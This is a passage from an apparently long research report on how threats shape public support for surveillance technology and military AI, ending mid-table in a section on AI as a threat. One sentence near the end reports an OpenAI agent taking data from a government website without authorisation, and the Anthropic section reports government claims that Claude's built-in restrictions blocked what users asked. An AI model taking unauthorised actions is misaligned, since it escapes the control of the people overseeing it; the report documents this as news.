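People may also limit their own speech without any new law. In 2025, 53% of Jewish Israelis and 70% of Arab Israelis preferred not to express political opinions in front of strangers (Hermann, Yohanani and colleagues, *The Israeli Democracy Index 2025*). Among Jews, the share was slightly over a third in 2017. The fight over the courts could have caused part of this rise, since it made political arguments more bitter before the war began.

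Support for emergency powers in Israel split along party lines. In November 2023, 52% of Israelis largely supported the government passing emergency regulations without a vote in parliament, including 74% of coalition voters and 39% of opposition voters, Al-Quds reports. The two sides were still divided after more than two years of war. In March 2026, Efrat (2026), in *War as a Lever for Political Change*, asked 810 people what changes to the system of government the security situation required. Many coalition supporters wanted to free the government from the Supreme Court, while many opposition supporters wanted the court and parliament to restrain the government more.

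### How war compares with terrorism

The Israeli results resemble the effects of terrorist attacks. People became less protective of liberties that they associated with the enemy, but their views on unrelated subjects barely changed, much as views on economic policy stayed the same after the London Bridge attacks. But this is weak evidence that war and terrorism affect public opinion in the same way, because the war began with the deadliest terrorist attack in Israel's history. The surveys can't separate the effect of that attack from the effect of the fighting that followed.

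Ukraine's war did not begin with a large terrorist attack, so it is a better test of the effect of war alone, and support for democracy rose there. One possible reason is that the invader is an autocracy, so Ukrainians can see defending their country as defending their freedom. Another is that Ukrainians live under the wartime restrictions themselves, whereas many of the Israeli proposals would mainly affect a minority that some Jewish Israelis associate with the enemy, like the special surveillance of Arabs in Huddy and colleagues' survey. The two countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show which explanation is right.

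There is even less evidence on surveillance, because none of these Ukrainian and Israeli questions were about it. The closest result is the support for inspecting social media in bin Oslan's experiment, and that support may be unrelated to the threat. The estimates from studies of terrorism are therefore a reasonable first guess for measures aimed at people the public links to the enemy, but a poor guide to support for democracy as a whole, which moved in the opposite direction in Ukraine.

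## Does a security threat raise support for AI surveillance?

Most of the research on terrorism, disease and war covered phone monitoring, curfews and emergency powers rather than facial recognition software. A 2019 survey experiment directly tested whether threat changes support for AI surveillance. The researchers ran it in Germany in August and repeated it in France, Spain and the United Kingdom in December, with samples that matched each country's population on gender, age and education.

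Every participant read that politicians from the governing parties wanted stricter surveillance laws. The laws would create an information system that combined communications data with video surveillance, including data from "facial recognition and motion detection techniques". The researchers randomly varied three further details:

- threat: no mention, or the number of recent terrorist attacks and deaths in the participant's country (in Germany, four attacks since mid-2016 "with a death toll of 15")
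- scope: no mention, a statement that the measures would affect all citizens, or a statement that they would affect "only potential criminals"
- data security: no mention, a statement that independent specialists were still discussing how secure the data would be, or a statement that they had found the system "by no means secure"

The first detail had two versions and the other two had three each, which made 18 different texts. Each participant read one text and then rated their support for the laws on an 11-point scale. Across all the texts, the share who answered above the midpoint ranged from 54% in Germany to 60% in the UK.

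The table shows how much some of the added details changed support, in standard deviations. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest estimate among the four countries. The last column applies the bell-curve assumption to a measure that starts with 50% support.

| Added detail | Change in support | Support if it started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Recent terrorist attacks | +0.26 to +0.48 | 60–68% |
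| Only potential criminals affected | +0.21 to +0.36 | 58–64% |
| All citizens affected | −0.07 to +0.02 (not significant) | 47–51% |
| Data not secure | −0.37 to −0.19 | 36–42% |

A sentence about past attacks therefore had a larger effect than the real attacks at London Bridge, which raised support for tough security policies by 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations. This is odd, because many participants must already have known about the attacks in their country. The effect was probably larger partly because the sentence also justified the law. Participants who didn't read it learned that politicians wanted a huge database but not why, so some may have rejected the proposal because it was unexplained. Those who did read it also answered only minutes later. The London figures are probably a better guide to how much a real attack would change support for facial recognition.

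The experiment also had no version without AI. It combined facial recognition and communications data in one package, so the results can't show whether a threat affects support for AI surveillance more or less than support for older methods.

Mentioning attacks raised trust in government slightly in Germany, France and the UK, but the effect was statistically significant only in Germany. As in the studies of real attacks, people could want more surveillance without trusting their leaders more.

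### Does a threat make dragnet surveillance more acceptable?

Telling participants that the measures would affect all citizens made no significant difference to their support. The researchers had expected it to lower support, but less so among people reminded of terrorism. Participants had probably already assumed that everyone would be affected, because facial recognition on video from public places can hardly avoid scanning everybody. Dragnet monitoring did lower support in Jäger's later German experiment, but that experiment concerned phone calls, letters and private messages, and it's easier to imagine the police limiting such monitoring to suspects.

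The second prediction was about an interaction, where the effect of one detail depends on another. Suppose average support without a threat is 5 out of 10 for a dragnet scheme and 6 for a targeted one. If a threat made dragnets especially acceptable, the scores might rise to 6.5 and 6.8, nearly closing the gap. If it affected both schemes equally, they might rise to 6 and 7. The researchers found no systematic departure from this equal effect in any of the four countries. People who valued security highly didn't react differently either.

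This null result is less certain than the main effects. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error in this design is at least twice that of a main effect. Estimating it equally well takes at least four times as many participants, so the study could have missed a modest interaction. There was some sign of the opposite pattern in Jäger's experiment, where threatened readers preferred targeted surveillance more clearly, but Jäger had not predicted that result.

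Neither experiment gives good evidence that a threat changes how people compare dragnet and targeted surveillance. If it doesn't, a government can expect an attack to raise support for a dragnet about as much as for a targeted scheme, although support for the dragnet may start lower.

### What later research adds

Very few researchers have repeated this kind of test. The main surveys on facial recognition and licence plate readers from 2025 and 2026 measure opinion in detail, but they didn't randomly expose people to a security threat. Evidence on how threat affects support for AI surveillance therefore still relies heavily on data from 2019.

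The closest recent experiment tested arguments about cameras rather than reminders of danger. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports a survey of 1,435 American adults in which accurate but one-sided messages shifted policy preferences by only 4.4 percentage points in one direction and 3.0 in the other. These small effects suggest that a single sentence may change opinion less once people have heard a lot about a technology. Opinion in England and Wales may be easier to change, because only 25% of people in the Home Office survey had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of facial recognition.

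In the same survey, respondents rated how acceptable live facial recognition would be in low-crime and high-crime areas.

| Area | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low crime | 14% | 22% | 45% | 15% |
| High crime | 45% | 34% | 15% | 3% |

The share who considered it always or usually acceptable was 36% for low-crime areas and 79% for high-crime areas. Under the bell-curve assumption, the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the average Islamist attack. But asking the same people about both areas encourages them to give different answers, and some may accept cameras in a high-crime area because they never go there. The comparison is good evidence that people think danger justifies surveillance, but it can't show how much they would change their minds if crime rose on their own street.

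### Facial recognition in Britain and the United States

Support for police facial recognition in Britain is broad but not very strong. In the Home Office survey, 64% of respondents supported it, but only 14% of respondents supported it strongly. Just 11% opposed it. King's College London and the civil liberties organisation Liberty surveyed over 2,000 adults in June 2025 for the college's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*. POST, the UK Parliament's office for research on science and technology, describes the results as similar to the Home Office's. This makes it less likely that the government's interest in the technology biased its figure.

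The King's College survey found significant gaps in awareness of how little regulation there is, so many of the British respondents may not know what they are supporting. In London, where police regularly use live facial recognition cameras, scepticism rose by 8% in a year, according to *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the cameras.

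Support for facial recognition in general rose from 42% of US registered voters in June 2019 to 48% in August 2025, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025). Majorities approved of its use by airport security, national security agencies and the police. The gap between Republicans and Democrats grew from 6 to 12 points over the same period. By 2025, a Republican administration was using facial recognition for immigration enforcement, so part of the gap may come from who controls the technology.

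A poll from June 2026 was less favourable. In YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), 43% of 1,003 American citizens supported banning the police from using facial recognition, 35% opposed a ban and 22% weren't sure. This doesn't prove that support fell after 2025, because the two polls used different questions and surveyed different groups.

YouGov also asked whether combating terrorism and crime justified collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data. Only 20% of respondents said it did, while 59% called the practice an unnecessary intrusion and 21% weren't sure. If an attack had the average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, support would rise to about 25%. Unsure respondents could shift more than this calculation allows, but even if some did, support would probably remain well below a majority.

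People were more divided when the question included a benefit. About 34% would give up more personal privacy if it reduced crime and terrorism, and 38% would not. This fits Garcia and Geva's finding that support depends on whether a measure seems to work.

### Purpose, target and accuracy

Support for the same technology depends heavily on its purpose. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 88.3% of Americans accepted licence plate readers for finding missing or abducted children, but only 17.7% accepted them for monitoring protests. This gap of about 71 points is far larger than any effect of threat in the experiments. A government that wants support for a camera network could therefore gain more by choosing a popular purpose than by reminding people of an attack.

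Many people who say they oppose any police use of live facial recognition to find suspects accept it for serious crimes. In the Home Office survey, 306 people said that police should never use it for this purpose. When asked about specific offences, 54% of them accepted it for murder and 52% for terrorism, while 30% rejected it for every offence. The near-identical figures for murder and terrorism support Mondak and Hurwitz's view that terrorism isn't a special case.

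Among British respondents, 64% considered protests an acceptable place for live facial recognition, while only 37% said the same of residential streets. They seemed much more comfortable than Americans with cameras at protests, but the British question was about where police could look for people on a watchlist, and the American one was about monitoring the protest itself. Someone may be happy for the police to find a wanted murderer in a crowd and still object to a list of everyone who attended.

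The target matters about as much as the purpose. YouGov asked Americans whether the government could acceptably monitor the online activity of various groups:

| Group | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected terrorists | 75% | 11% |
| Suspected domestic extremists | 69% | 14% |
| Muslims | 36% | 45% |
| People who attend protests | 34% | 51% |
| Journalists | 29% | 54% |
| US citizens | 24% | 60% |

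When YouGov asked about using facial recognition to monitor a citizen in public, 9% said it was always acceptable, 26% said it never was, and 52% accepted it only when the person was under investigation for a crime. Live facial recognition can't fully meet that condition, because it scans everyone. Many of the 52% might support a watchlist but oppose scanning everyone to find the people on it.

Companies and governments have a reason to emphasise that surveillance targets people on a watchlist. In the 2019 experiment, describing the system as affecting only potential criminals raised support in every country, even though a real system would scan many other people. In a survey for the surveillance company LiveView, covered in KSL's *Americans support targeted AI surveillance, oppose 'indiscriminate' monitoring*, Americans similarly supported using technology to identify known violent offenders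 but opposed using it to track ordinary citizens, though a camera network can do both.

People worry about the accuracy of facial recognition mainly because of what a mistake could do to them. Only 19% of the Home Office's respondents were concerned that the technology is unreliable or inaccurate, but 49% were concerned about false identification of suspects. In a poll of 2,000 UK adults described in Ethical Marketing News' *Britons want a say on facial recognition*, 61% worried that errors could wrongly implicate people. People can have these concerns and still think the software is usually right. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 innocent passers-by, it would have produced about 47 false alerts among the 470,000 people who passed the cameras in Croydon.

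An even larger share of the Home Office's respondents, 68%, were concerned that someone could misuse or hack the technology. The 2019 experiment suggests that such concerns affect support, since telling people that the data weren't secure reduced support by almost as much as mentioning terrorism raised it. Most of the British respondents still supported facial recognition, but support varied widely with trust in the police, from 81% among those who trusted them completely to 30% among those who didn't trust them at all.

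### The American backlash against licence plate cameras

*What We Know* (Seets, 2026) traces licence plate readers to terrorism investigations in the United Kingdom in the mid-1970s. American police now use them for all kinds of crime. The leading supplier, Flock Safety, has more than 100,000 cameras in the United States and estimates that they helped with over a million investigations in 2025.

By the summer of 2026, Flock's license plate cameras had become a national controversy. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) describes opposition across the political spectrum, driven by privacy concerns and suspected police misuse. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 54.4% opposed police use of plate readers in their community and 34.6% supported it. Opposition was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 67.6%. Among those 65 or older it was 40.6%, and they were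 the only age group in which supporters outnumbered opponents.

Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) reports similar results from a mid-September survey of registered voters. Voters opposed police use of Flock cameras by 23 points, with 17% unsure, which implies a split of roughly 53% to 30%. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans were concerned about the cameras. "MAGA Republicans" were the only partisan group with more supporters than opponents, by 46% to 40%. TechRadar's *Trump backs Flock license plate cameras* reports that President Trump has backed the cameras and cites another survey in which 47% were opposed.

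CivicScience, a polling company, found that 43% of American adults at least somewhat supported license plate readers and 36% opposed them. Support was 59% among Republicans and 45% among Democrats. Other polls have found more opposition. Differences in wording, samples or timing could explain the gap, so the level of opposition is uncertain.

Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of respondents in the National Policing Institute's survey favoured keeping existing plate-reader programmes. So some must have opposed plate readers in general but preferred to keep the ones already in use. They may have imagined keeping them under stricter rules, or worried about what would happen to investigations without them.

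Opposition has nonetheless had consequences. Carter (2026), in *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states*, counted about 98 cities that had dropped Flock or disabled their plate readers since 2021, including about 23 between January and early August 2026. The Institute for Justice (2026), whose lawyers oppose warrantless use of the cameras, launched a database of cancelled contracts. Members of Congress have proposed bills to ban plate readers or regulate them more tightly, and the cameras became an issue in the midterm elections (PBS News, *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*, 2026).

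These events are better evidence of real opposition than survey answers, but they may reflect a determined minority. The United States has around 18,000 police agencies, so 98 cities are a small share. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 11.6% of people said that worries about plate readers had influenced which routes they drove or whether they made a trip in the previous year. That is a substantial share, but much smaller than the share who told pollsters they opposed the cameras.

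### Does misuse by police now outweigh fear of crime?

News stories have given Americans specific reasons to distrust those who search the data. Tangle (2026), a political newsletter, lists allegations that one officer tracked his estranged wife's movements more than 700 times and that another shared an undercover agent's licence plate details with a suspected drug dealer. In Trüdinger's terms, such stories raise liberty threat without changing security threat.

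People seem to object more to what the cameras do routinely, such as recording innocent drivers, than to misuse by individual officers. When Navigator asked people to choose their top three concerns from a list of eight, about a third chose the collection of information on people not suspected of a crime, a third chose collection without consent, and almost as many chose the government's ability to track where people go every day. Only about a quarter chose stalking.

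The stories may still have started the backlash by drawing attention to the cameras. City Journal's *Police Tech’s PR Problem* (2026), a commentary that supports police technology, argues that a few news reports can turn the public against tools it had barely noticed. But some cities had ended their contracts before the main reports of misuse in August. In February, Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) linked those decisions to President Trump's immigration crackdown. Without regular polls from before 2026, it's hard to separate these causes.

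Navigator asked people to weigh privacy against safety, and 55% agreed that fighting crime should not require constant surveillance of everyone and collecting information on millions of innocent Americans. This is weak evidence that privacy now matters more to people than crime, because the wording is slanted heavily against the cameras. The National Policing Institute's survey shows how many people would support them if the question were about finding a kidnapped child.

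Stricter rules might reduce concern about misuse. In August 2026, Flock announced that it would require police departments to use a system that flags suspicious searches, lock out apparent problem users until their department reviews them, and make officers enter a case code before searching. It also cut the default storage period to seven days, which departments can change. City Journal cites the data scientist Andrew Wheeler, who points out that deleting old records hampers long murder investigations but doesn't stop a stalker from searching every week. He would keep the data longer and require a warrant to search past movements.

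In the National Policing Institute's survey, 57.5% of respondents said their support would increase if their police department adopted the safeguards they had chosen, and 2.9% said it would fall. Asked which safeguard would most raise their confidence, 41.8% chose an independent external audit, more than any other. But people are often poor at predicting how their opinions will change, and the question doesn't measure how many opponents would become supporters. Comparing opinion in cities before and after an audit would be more convincing.

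The backlash also came as the United States seemed to be heading for another record-low murder rate, according to the same City Journal commentary. In the threshold model from the pandemic research, people who perceive little risk have little reason to accept a measure they dislike, so the model would predict opposition in 2026 even if attitudes to privacy had not changed. A terrorist attack or a sharp rise in crime could restore some of the lost support.

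If the effects in the 2019 experiment add up, a reminder of terrorism (0.35 standard deviations) would raise support from 50% to roughly 64%, and a warning that the data weren't secure (−0.30) would then lower it to roughly 52%. Misuse by the police might reduce support more than data theft by criminals, because the police are the people asking for the cameras.

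## Does fear of a rival country weaken public support for limits on military AI?

Governments often justify military AI by citing foreign threats rather than crime or terrorism at home. The argument is that a country could lose a war if it limits its own weapons and its rivals don't. Many Americans seem to find this persuasive. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39% of Americans supported US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use against other countries, while 48% opposed it. If other nations developed such weapons first, 53% would support US development and 32% would oppose it.

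Gallup conducted this survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works to strengthen America in technological competition with countries such as China. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 3,128 adults took part online in April and May 2025, and strong support rose from 12% to 25% under the second condition. The headline names China, but the published results concern other nations in general.

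Under the bell-curve assumption, a rise from 39% to 53% is a shift of about 0.35 standard deviations, twice the effect of an average Islamist attack. But Vigers and Lall don't say whether Gallup asked everyone both questions or asked each question of a random half of the sample. They write that opinion shifts when Americans consider other nations going first, which suggests that the same people answered both.

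If Gallup randomised the questions, the 14-point difference is the effect of adding the condition. If it asked them in sequence, people could see the contrast and may have felt that the second question called for a different answer. The result would then show that many Americans consider foreign weapons a good reason to build their own, but not how much news of such weapons would change their views. Either way, the condition was hypothetical. Many respondents may also have had foreign weapons in mind when they answered the first question, since 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades.

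Better evidence of cause and effect comes from an experiment on 2,500 Americans by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), *AI on the Battlefield?*. Telling people that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for developing them. Telling people that allies were doing so also raised support, which is harder to explain by fear. People may see less point in holding back once other countries have gone ahead. Competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield, so people can want their country to match its rivals and still prefer that nobody had the weapons.

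Other reasons for building the weapons can also raise support. A survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter had found widespread opposition to autonomous weapons. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz describes a follow-up experiment in which support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, using arguments about military effectiveness and protecting American troops. He used a convenience sample rather than a representative one, and none of his texts described the weapons as worse than the alternatives, which he suspected would have increased opposition.

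The type of enemy may matter less. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for using the weapons did not differ significantly by whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. But both versions described an enemy, so the experiment doesn't show how people would answer without one.

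### Six military uses in nine countries

Most of what armies do with AI doesn't involve autonomous weapons, so Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about six military uses that differ in whether they involve lethal force and in how much they leave to the machine. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate each use was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

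| | AI supports a decision | AI recommends and people stay in control | AI acts by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying potential targets for air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

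In every country, the non-lethal uses got higher average ratings than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system got the lowest rating of all six. The gap was especially large in Europe and smaller in China and Taiwan, where overall support was higher.

Even so, the public in most of the countries surveyed did not clearly reject the autonomous system. Its average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a defence system, and a weapon designed for attack might have been rated lower.

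Jungherr and colleagues then examined which other attitudes were associated with support for the six uses taken together. The table shows some of their results. The last column compares people at opposite ends of each 7-point scale, assuming every step has the same effect.

| Attitude | Change in support per point | Difference between the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 | +2.7 |
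| Military force is sometimes necessary (hawkishness) | +0.17 | +1.0 |
| The international order works | +0.10 | +0.6 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 | −0.1 |
| Machines should never make life-and-death decisions | −0.01 (no clear link) | −0.1 |

People who think AI will help the economy and the government are much more likely to accept its military use. This belief is the strongest predictor of support, and it has little to do with foreign threats. Jungherr and colleagues had also expected more support among people who thought international rules were failing, because such people might see more need for military strength, but found less support among them.

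In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI. Each additional point of distrust went with only 0.04 or 0.05 points more support, so a German or Finn who completely distrusted Russia would be about 0.2 to 0.3 points more supportive than one who completely trusted it. There was no clear link in the other five countries. Trust in China was not clearly linked to support anywhere, even in Taiwan and the United States.

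These results may understate the effect of a rival. Someone can distrust Russia but think it too weak to attack. One measure of hawkishness was whether respondents thought their country should do everything possible, including using force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. People who fear Russia would probably agree, so part of the effect of that fear may be counted as an effect of hawkishness. The survey also didn't test how people would react to news that Russia or China had built a particular weapon. On the other hand, Jungherr and colleagues hadn't planned to analyze the powers separately, and they examined 27 combinations of country and power, so some of the weak links could be due to chance.

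Moral opposition to autonomous killing was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole, but it clearly reduced support for the fully autonomous lethal system. People who think a machine should never decide whom to kill may not mind software that proposes targets to an officer. If so, public opinion could restrain fully autonomous weapons while leaving armies free to use AI for most other tasks, including choosing targets for air strikes.

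### Would Americans give up the lead over China?

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most registered voters in the United States, when asked to choose, wanted stricter AI rules even if that potentially meant giving China the lead. Opponents of regulation often argue that strict rules would have this effect. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 voters in April 2026. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. A similar survey in March 2025 also found majority support for stricter rules, although most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

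The 2025 Gallup survey had similar results. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Yet 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

The 80% who want to keep the rules and the 53% who would build autonomous weapons if others did so first don't hold contradictory views, because the rules in question aren't limits on weapons. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third of respondents held both views. Rules on data security protect the respondents themselves, while limits on weapons may mainly protect people in other countries, and dropping those limits can look like a way to make Americans safer. The polls by Gallup and Change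 Research therefore show that competition hasn't turned most people against AI regulation, but they provide little evidence about whether people would accept falling behind in a war.

Americans care about leading in AI, though surveys differ on how much. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical, with 72% at 6 or more and 38% at 10.

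Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted in June 2026. In it, 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% considered it somewhat important, and 22% considered it not too important or not at all important. Republicans (54%) were more likely than Democrats (34%) to call it extremely or very important. The 2025 and 2026 results use different scales, so it is impossible to tell whether Americans cared less in 2026.

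Neither survey measured what people would give up for the United States to lead in AI. People can also want their country to lead without fearing China. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership but weren't more worried about Chinese leadership, which suggests that many of them want the benefits of the technology. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, while only 12% thought the United States was.

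An earlier experiment tested arguments about an arms race directly. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told all their American participants that analysts believed the United States and China were starting an AI arms race, with investment in surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

- a senior national security official argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China
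- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to people to use AI for the good of humanity

Participants then rated how much they agreed with two statements. One favoured more investment in military AI even if it worsened the race, and the other favoured cooperation with China even if the United States lost some advantages. On average, participants weakly agreed with both. Zhang and Dafoe report in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, that answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

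The official's argument for staying ahead of China had no clear effect. Only the article with Musk's warning did, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. This result could be due to chance, and it's unclear why Hawking's article, which also warned of catastrophic war, had no clear effect. The official's article may have made little difference because all participants had already read about the arms race. Bin Oslan's experiment had the same problem, since every participant read a warning of conflict with China.

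Rivalry can therefore raise support for building a weapon without making people indifferent to an arms race. The pollsters did not randomly vary what people were told about rivals' actions and then ask each person about developing weapons, using them without human control and accepting international limits. A survey that did so would show which limits lose the most support when people are told of a foreign threat.

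### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the US government and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publicly disagreed over limits on military AI. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that in late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to allow broader military use of Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop two conditions, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans.

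President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Within hours, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

Hegseth held that AI companies have a duty to support national defence without conditions. The government also argued that Claude could be unreliable in military operations. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the government and Anthropic disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing overseas operation. In court, government lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to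 evaluate like physical hardware.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was violating its right to free speech by retaliating against it for its views. It also accused the government of misusing a national security law and avoiding the normal process for cancelling contracts.

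Two courts reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic in separate cases. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the government. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different law. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view of the risk and held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance competing risks. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling was still in effect at that point.

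### Whose limits do people support?

Three organisations published polls during the first weeks of the dispute, and each had an interest in the subject:

- The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes innovation and counts technology companies among its funders, commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults. Morning Consult carried it out on 25 February, before the formal designation, for ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).
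- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigns for safeguards on AI. Its president and its vice president of policy had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. Rocco (2026), in *New Poll*, presents its survey of 2,200 adults, which Morning Consult conducted from 6 to 8 March.
- Change Research, which has mostly worked for Democratic and progressive clients, surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March.

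ITIF and ARI got similar answers about human control. In ITIF's survey, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In ARI's survey, 75% agreed that such decisions should involve meaningful human judgement rather than being left entirely to AI. Both statements are easy to agree with because neither includes a drawback of human control, such as losing a battle to an enemy with faster weapons.

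ITIF also found that only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred research without deployment and 13% opposed even research. But 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand them and defend against enemies who might use them. This helps explain the Gallup result, because some of the people who would build autonomous weapons if other countries did so first may want them as a precaution and still oppose deploying them.

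The polls by ITIF and Change Research asked about the power of companies in several ways.

| Question | Poll | For the company's limits | For government or military power |
|---|---|---|---|
| May companies restrict uses such as autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | ITIF | 53% | 29% |
| Is penalising Anthropic overreach or necessary for national security? (people aware of the dispute) | ITIF | 50% | 35% |
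| Should the government use emergency laws to force AI companies to comply? | ITIF | 45% | 35% |
| Who should decide if a company objects to a military use? | Change Research | 42% | 17% |
| Which side are you on, Anthropic's or Hegseth's? | Change Research | 47% | 31% |

The company's side led on every question but had a clear majority on only one. When asked who should decide, another 23% wanted the company and the military to work out a compromise. Several who chose "something else" asked for Congress to set the rules. ITIF found that only 14% most trusted the military with decisions about AI and only 14% most trusted AI companies, while 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board and 25% weren't sure.

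It is reassuring that the polls agree even though their sponsors and questions differed. But none of the sponsors strongly supported the Pentagon's position, and a sponsor that did might have emphasised soldiers' lives or the danger of a model refusing an order. Many respondents also knew little about the dispute. In ITIF's survey, 56% had heard not much or nothing at all about it, and only 12% had heard a lot.

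Democrats and Republicans agreed that people should control lethal force. They disagreed about whether a company should be able to insist on it.

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision on lethal force | ITIF | 81% | 81% |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses of their AI | ITIF | 58% | 43% |
| On Anthropic's side in the dispute | Change Research | 78% | 14% |
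| Supports using emergency laws to force companies to comply | ITIF | 28% | 54% |

Republicans in Change Research's survey sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%, although Change Research describes support for Anthropic as holding across party lines. Many more Republicans supported company restrictions when ITIF asked a general question. The mention of Hegseth, a member of a Republican administration, may explain the difference, but the samples and dates also differed.

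People can side with the Pentagon against Anthropic for reasons other than fear of a foreign enemy. Trump voters who commented in the Change Research survey commonly argued that a company that takes public money should let the government use its product freely. One compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer forbidding customers to use its forks with their right hand.

The polls also can't isolate the effect of a war. Jungherr and colleagues note that the United States carried out air strikes on Iran in 2026, reportedly using AI to help select targets. The strikes were in the news by early March, when Change Research found more voters on Anthropic's side than on Hegseth's. This suggests that military action didn't immediately turn most people against company limits, but we can't tell whether support had fallen since February, because ITIF's poll that month asked different questions.

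Support for emergency laws is a more direct measure of how much power people would give the government. Thirty-five percent supported using these laws to force companies to comply, 45% opposed it, and 20% were unsure. If a foreign threat had the same effect as an average Islamist attack, support would rise to about 41%. If the effect were as large as the difference between answers to Gallup's two weapons questions, support would reach about 49%. The 49% figure is probably too high for most crises, because Gallup asked people about a weapon that would match their rivals' weapons, while emergency laws would give their own government power over American companies.

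## How do people respond when the threat comes from AI itself?

The polls about Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned whether a company could withhold its AI from the state, but AI systems can also be the source of the danger. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out tasks on its own) took data from an Australian government website without authorisation.

A government can respond to an incident caused by AI in two ways. It can regulate AI developers, by testing or licensing their models or forcing companies to withdraw them. Or it can use AI on the public, for example by monitoring what people ask chatbots or automating more police work. Fear of AI could raise support for one response, both or neither.

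The first response mostly restricts companies, while the second restricts the people answering the survey. Some measures would do both. For example, a law requiring developers to report suspicious users to the police would regulate the companies and put their customers under surveillance.

### What worries people about AI?

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want to slow AI development but not stop it. Concern was also widespread in two other American polls from that autumn, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on 30 September 2026, and an AP-NORC poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The table gives results from both.

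| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
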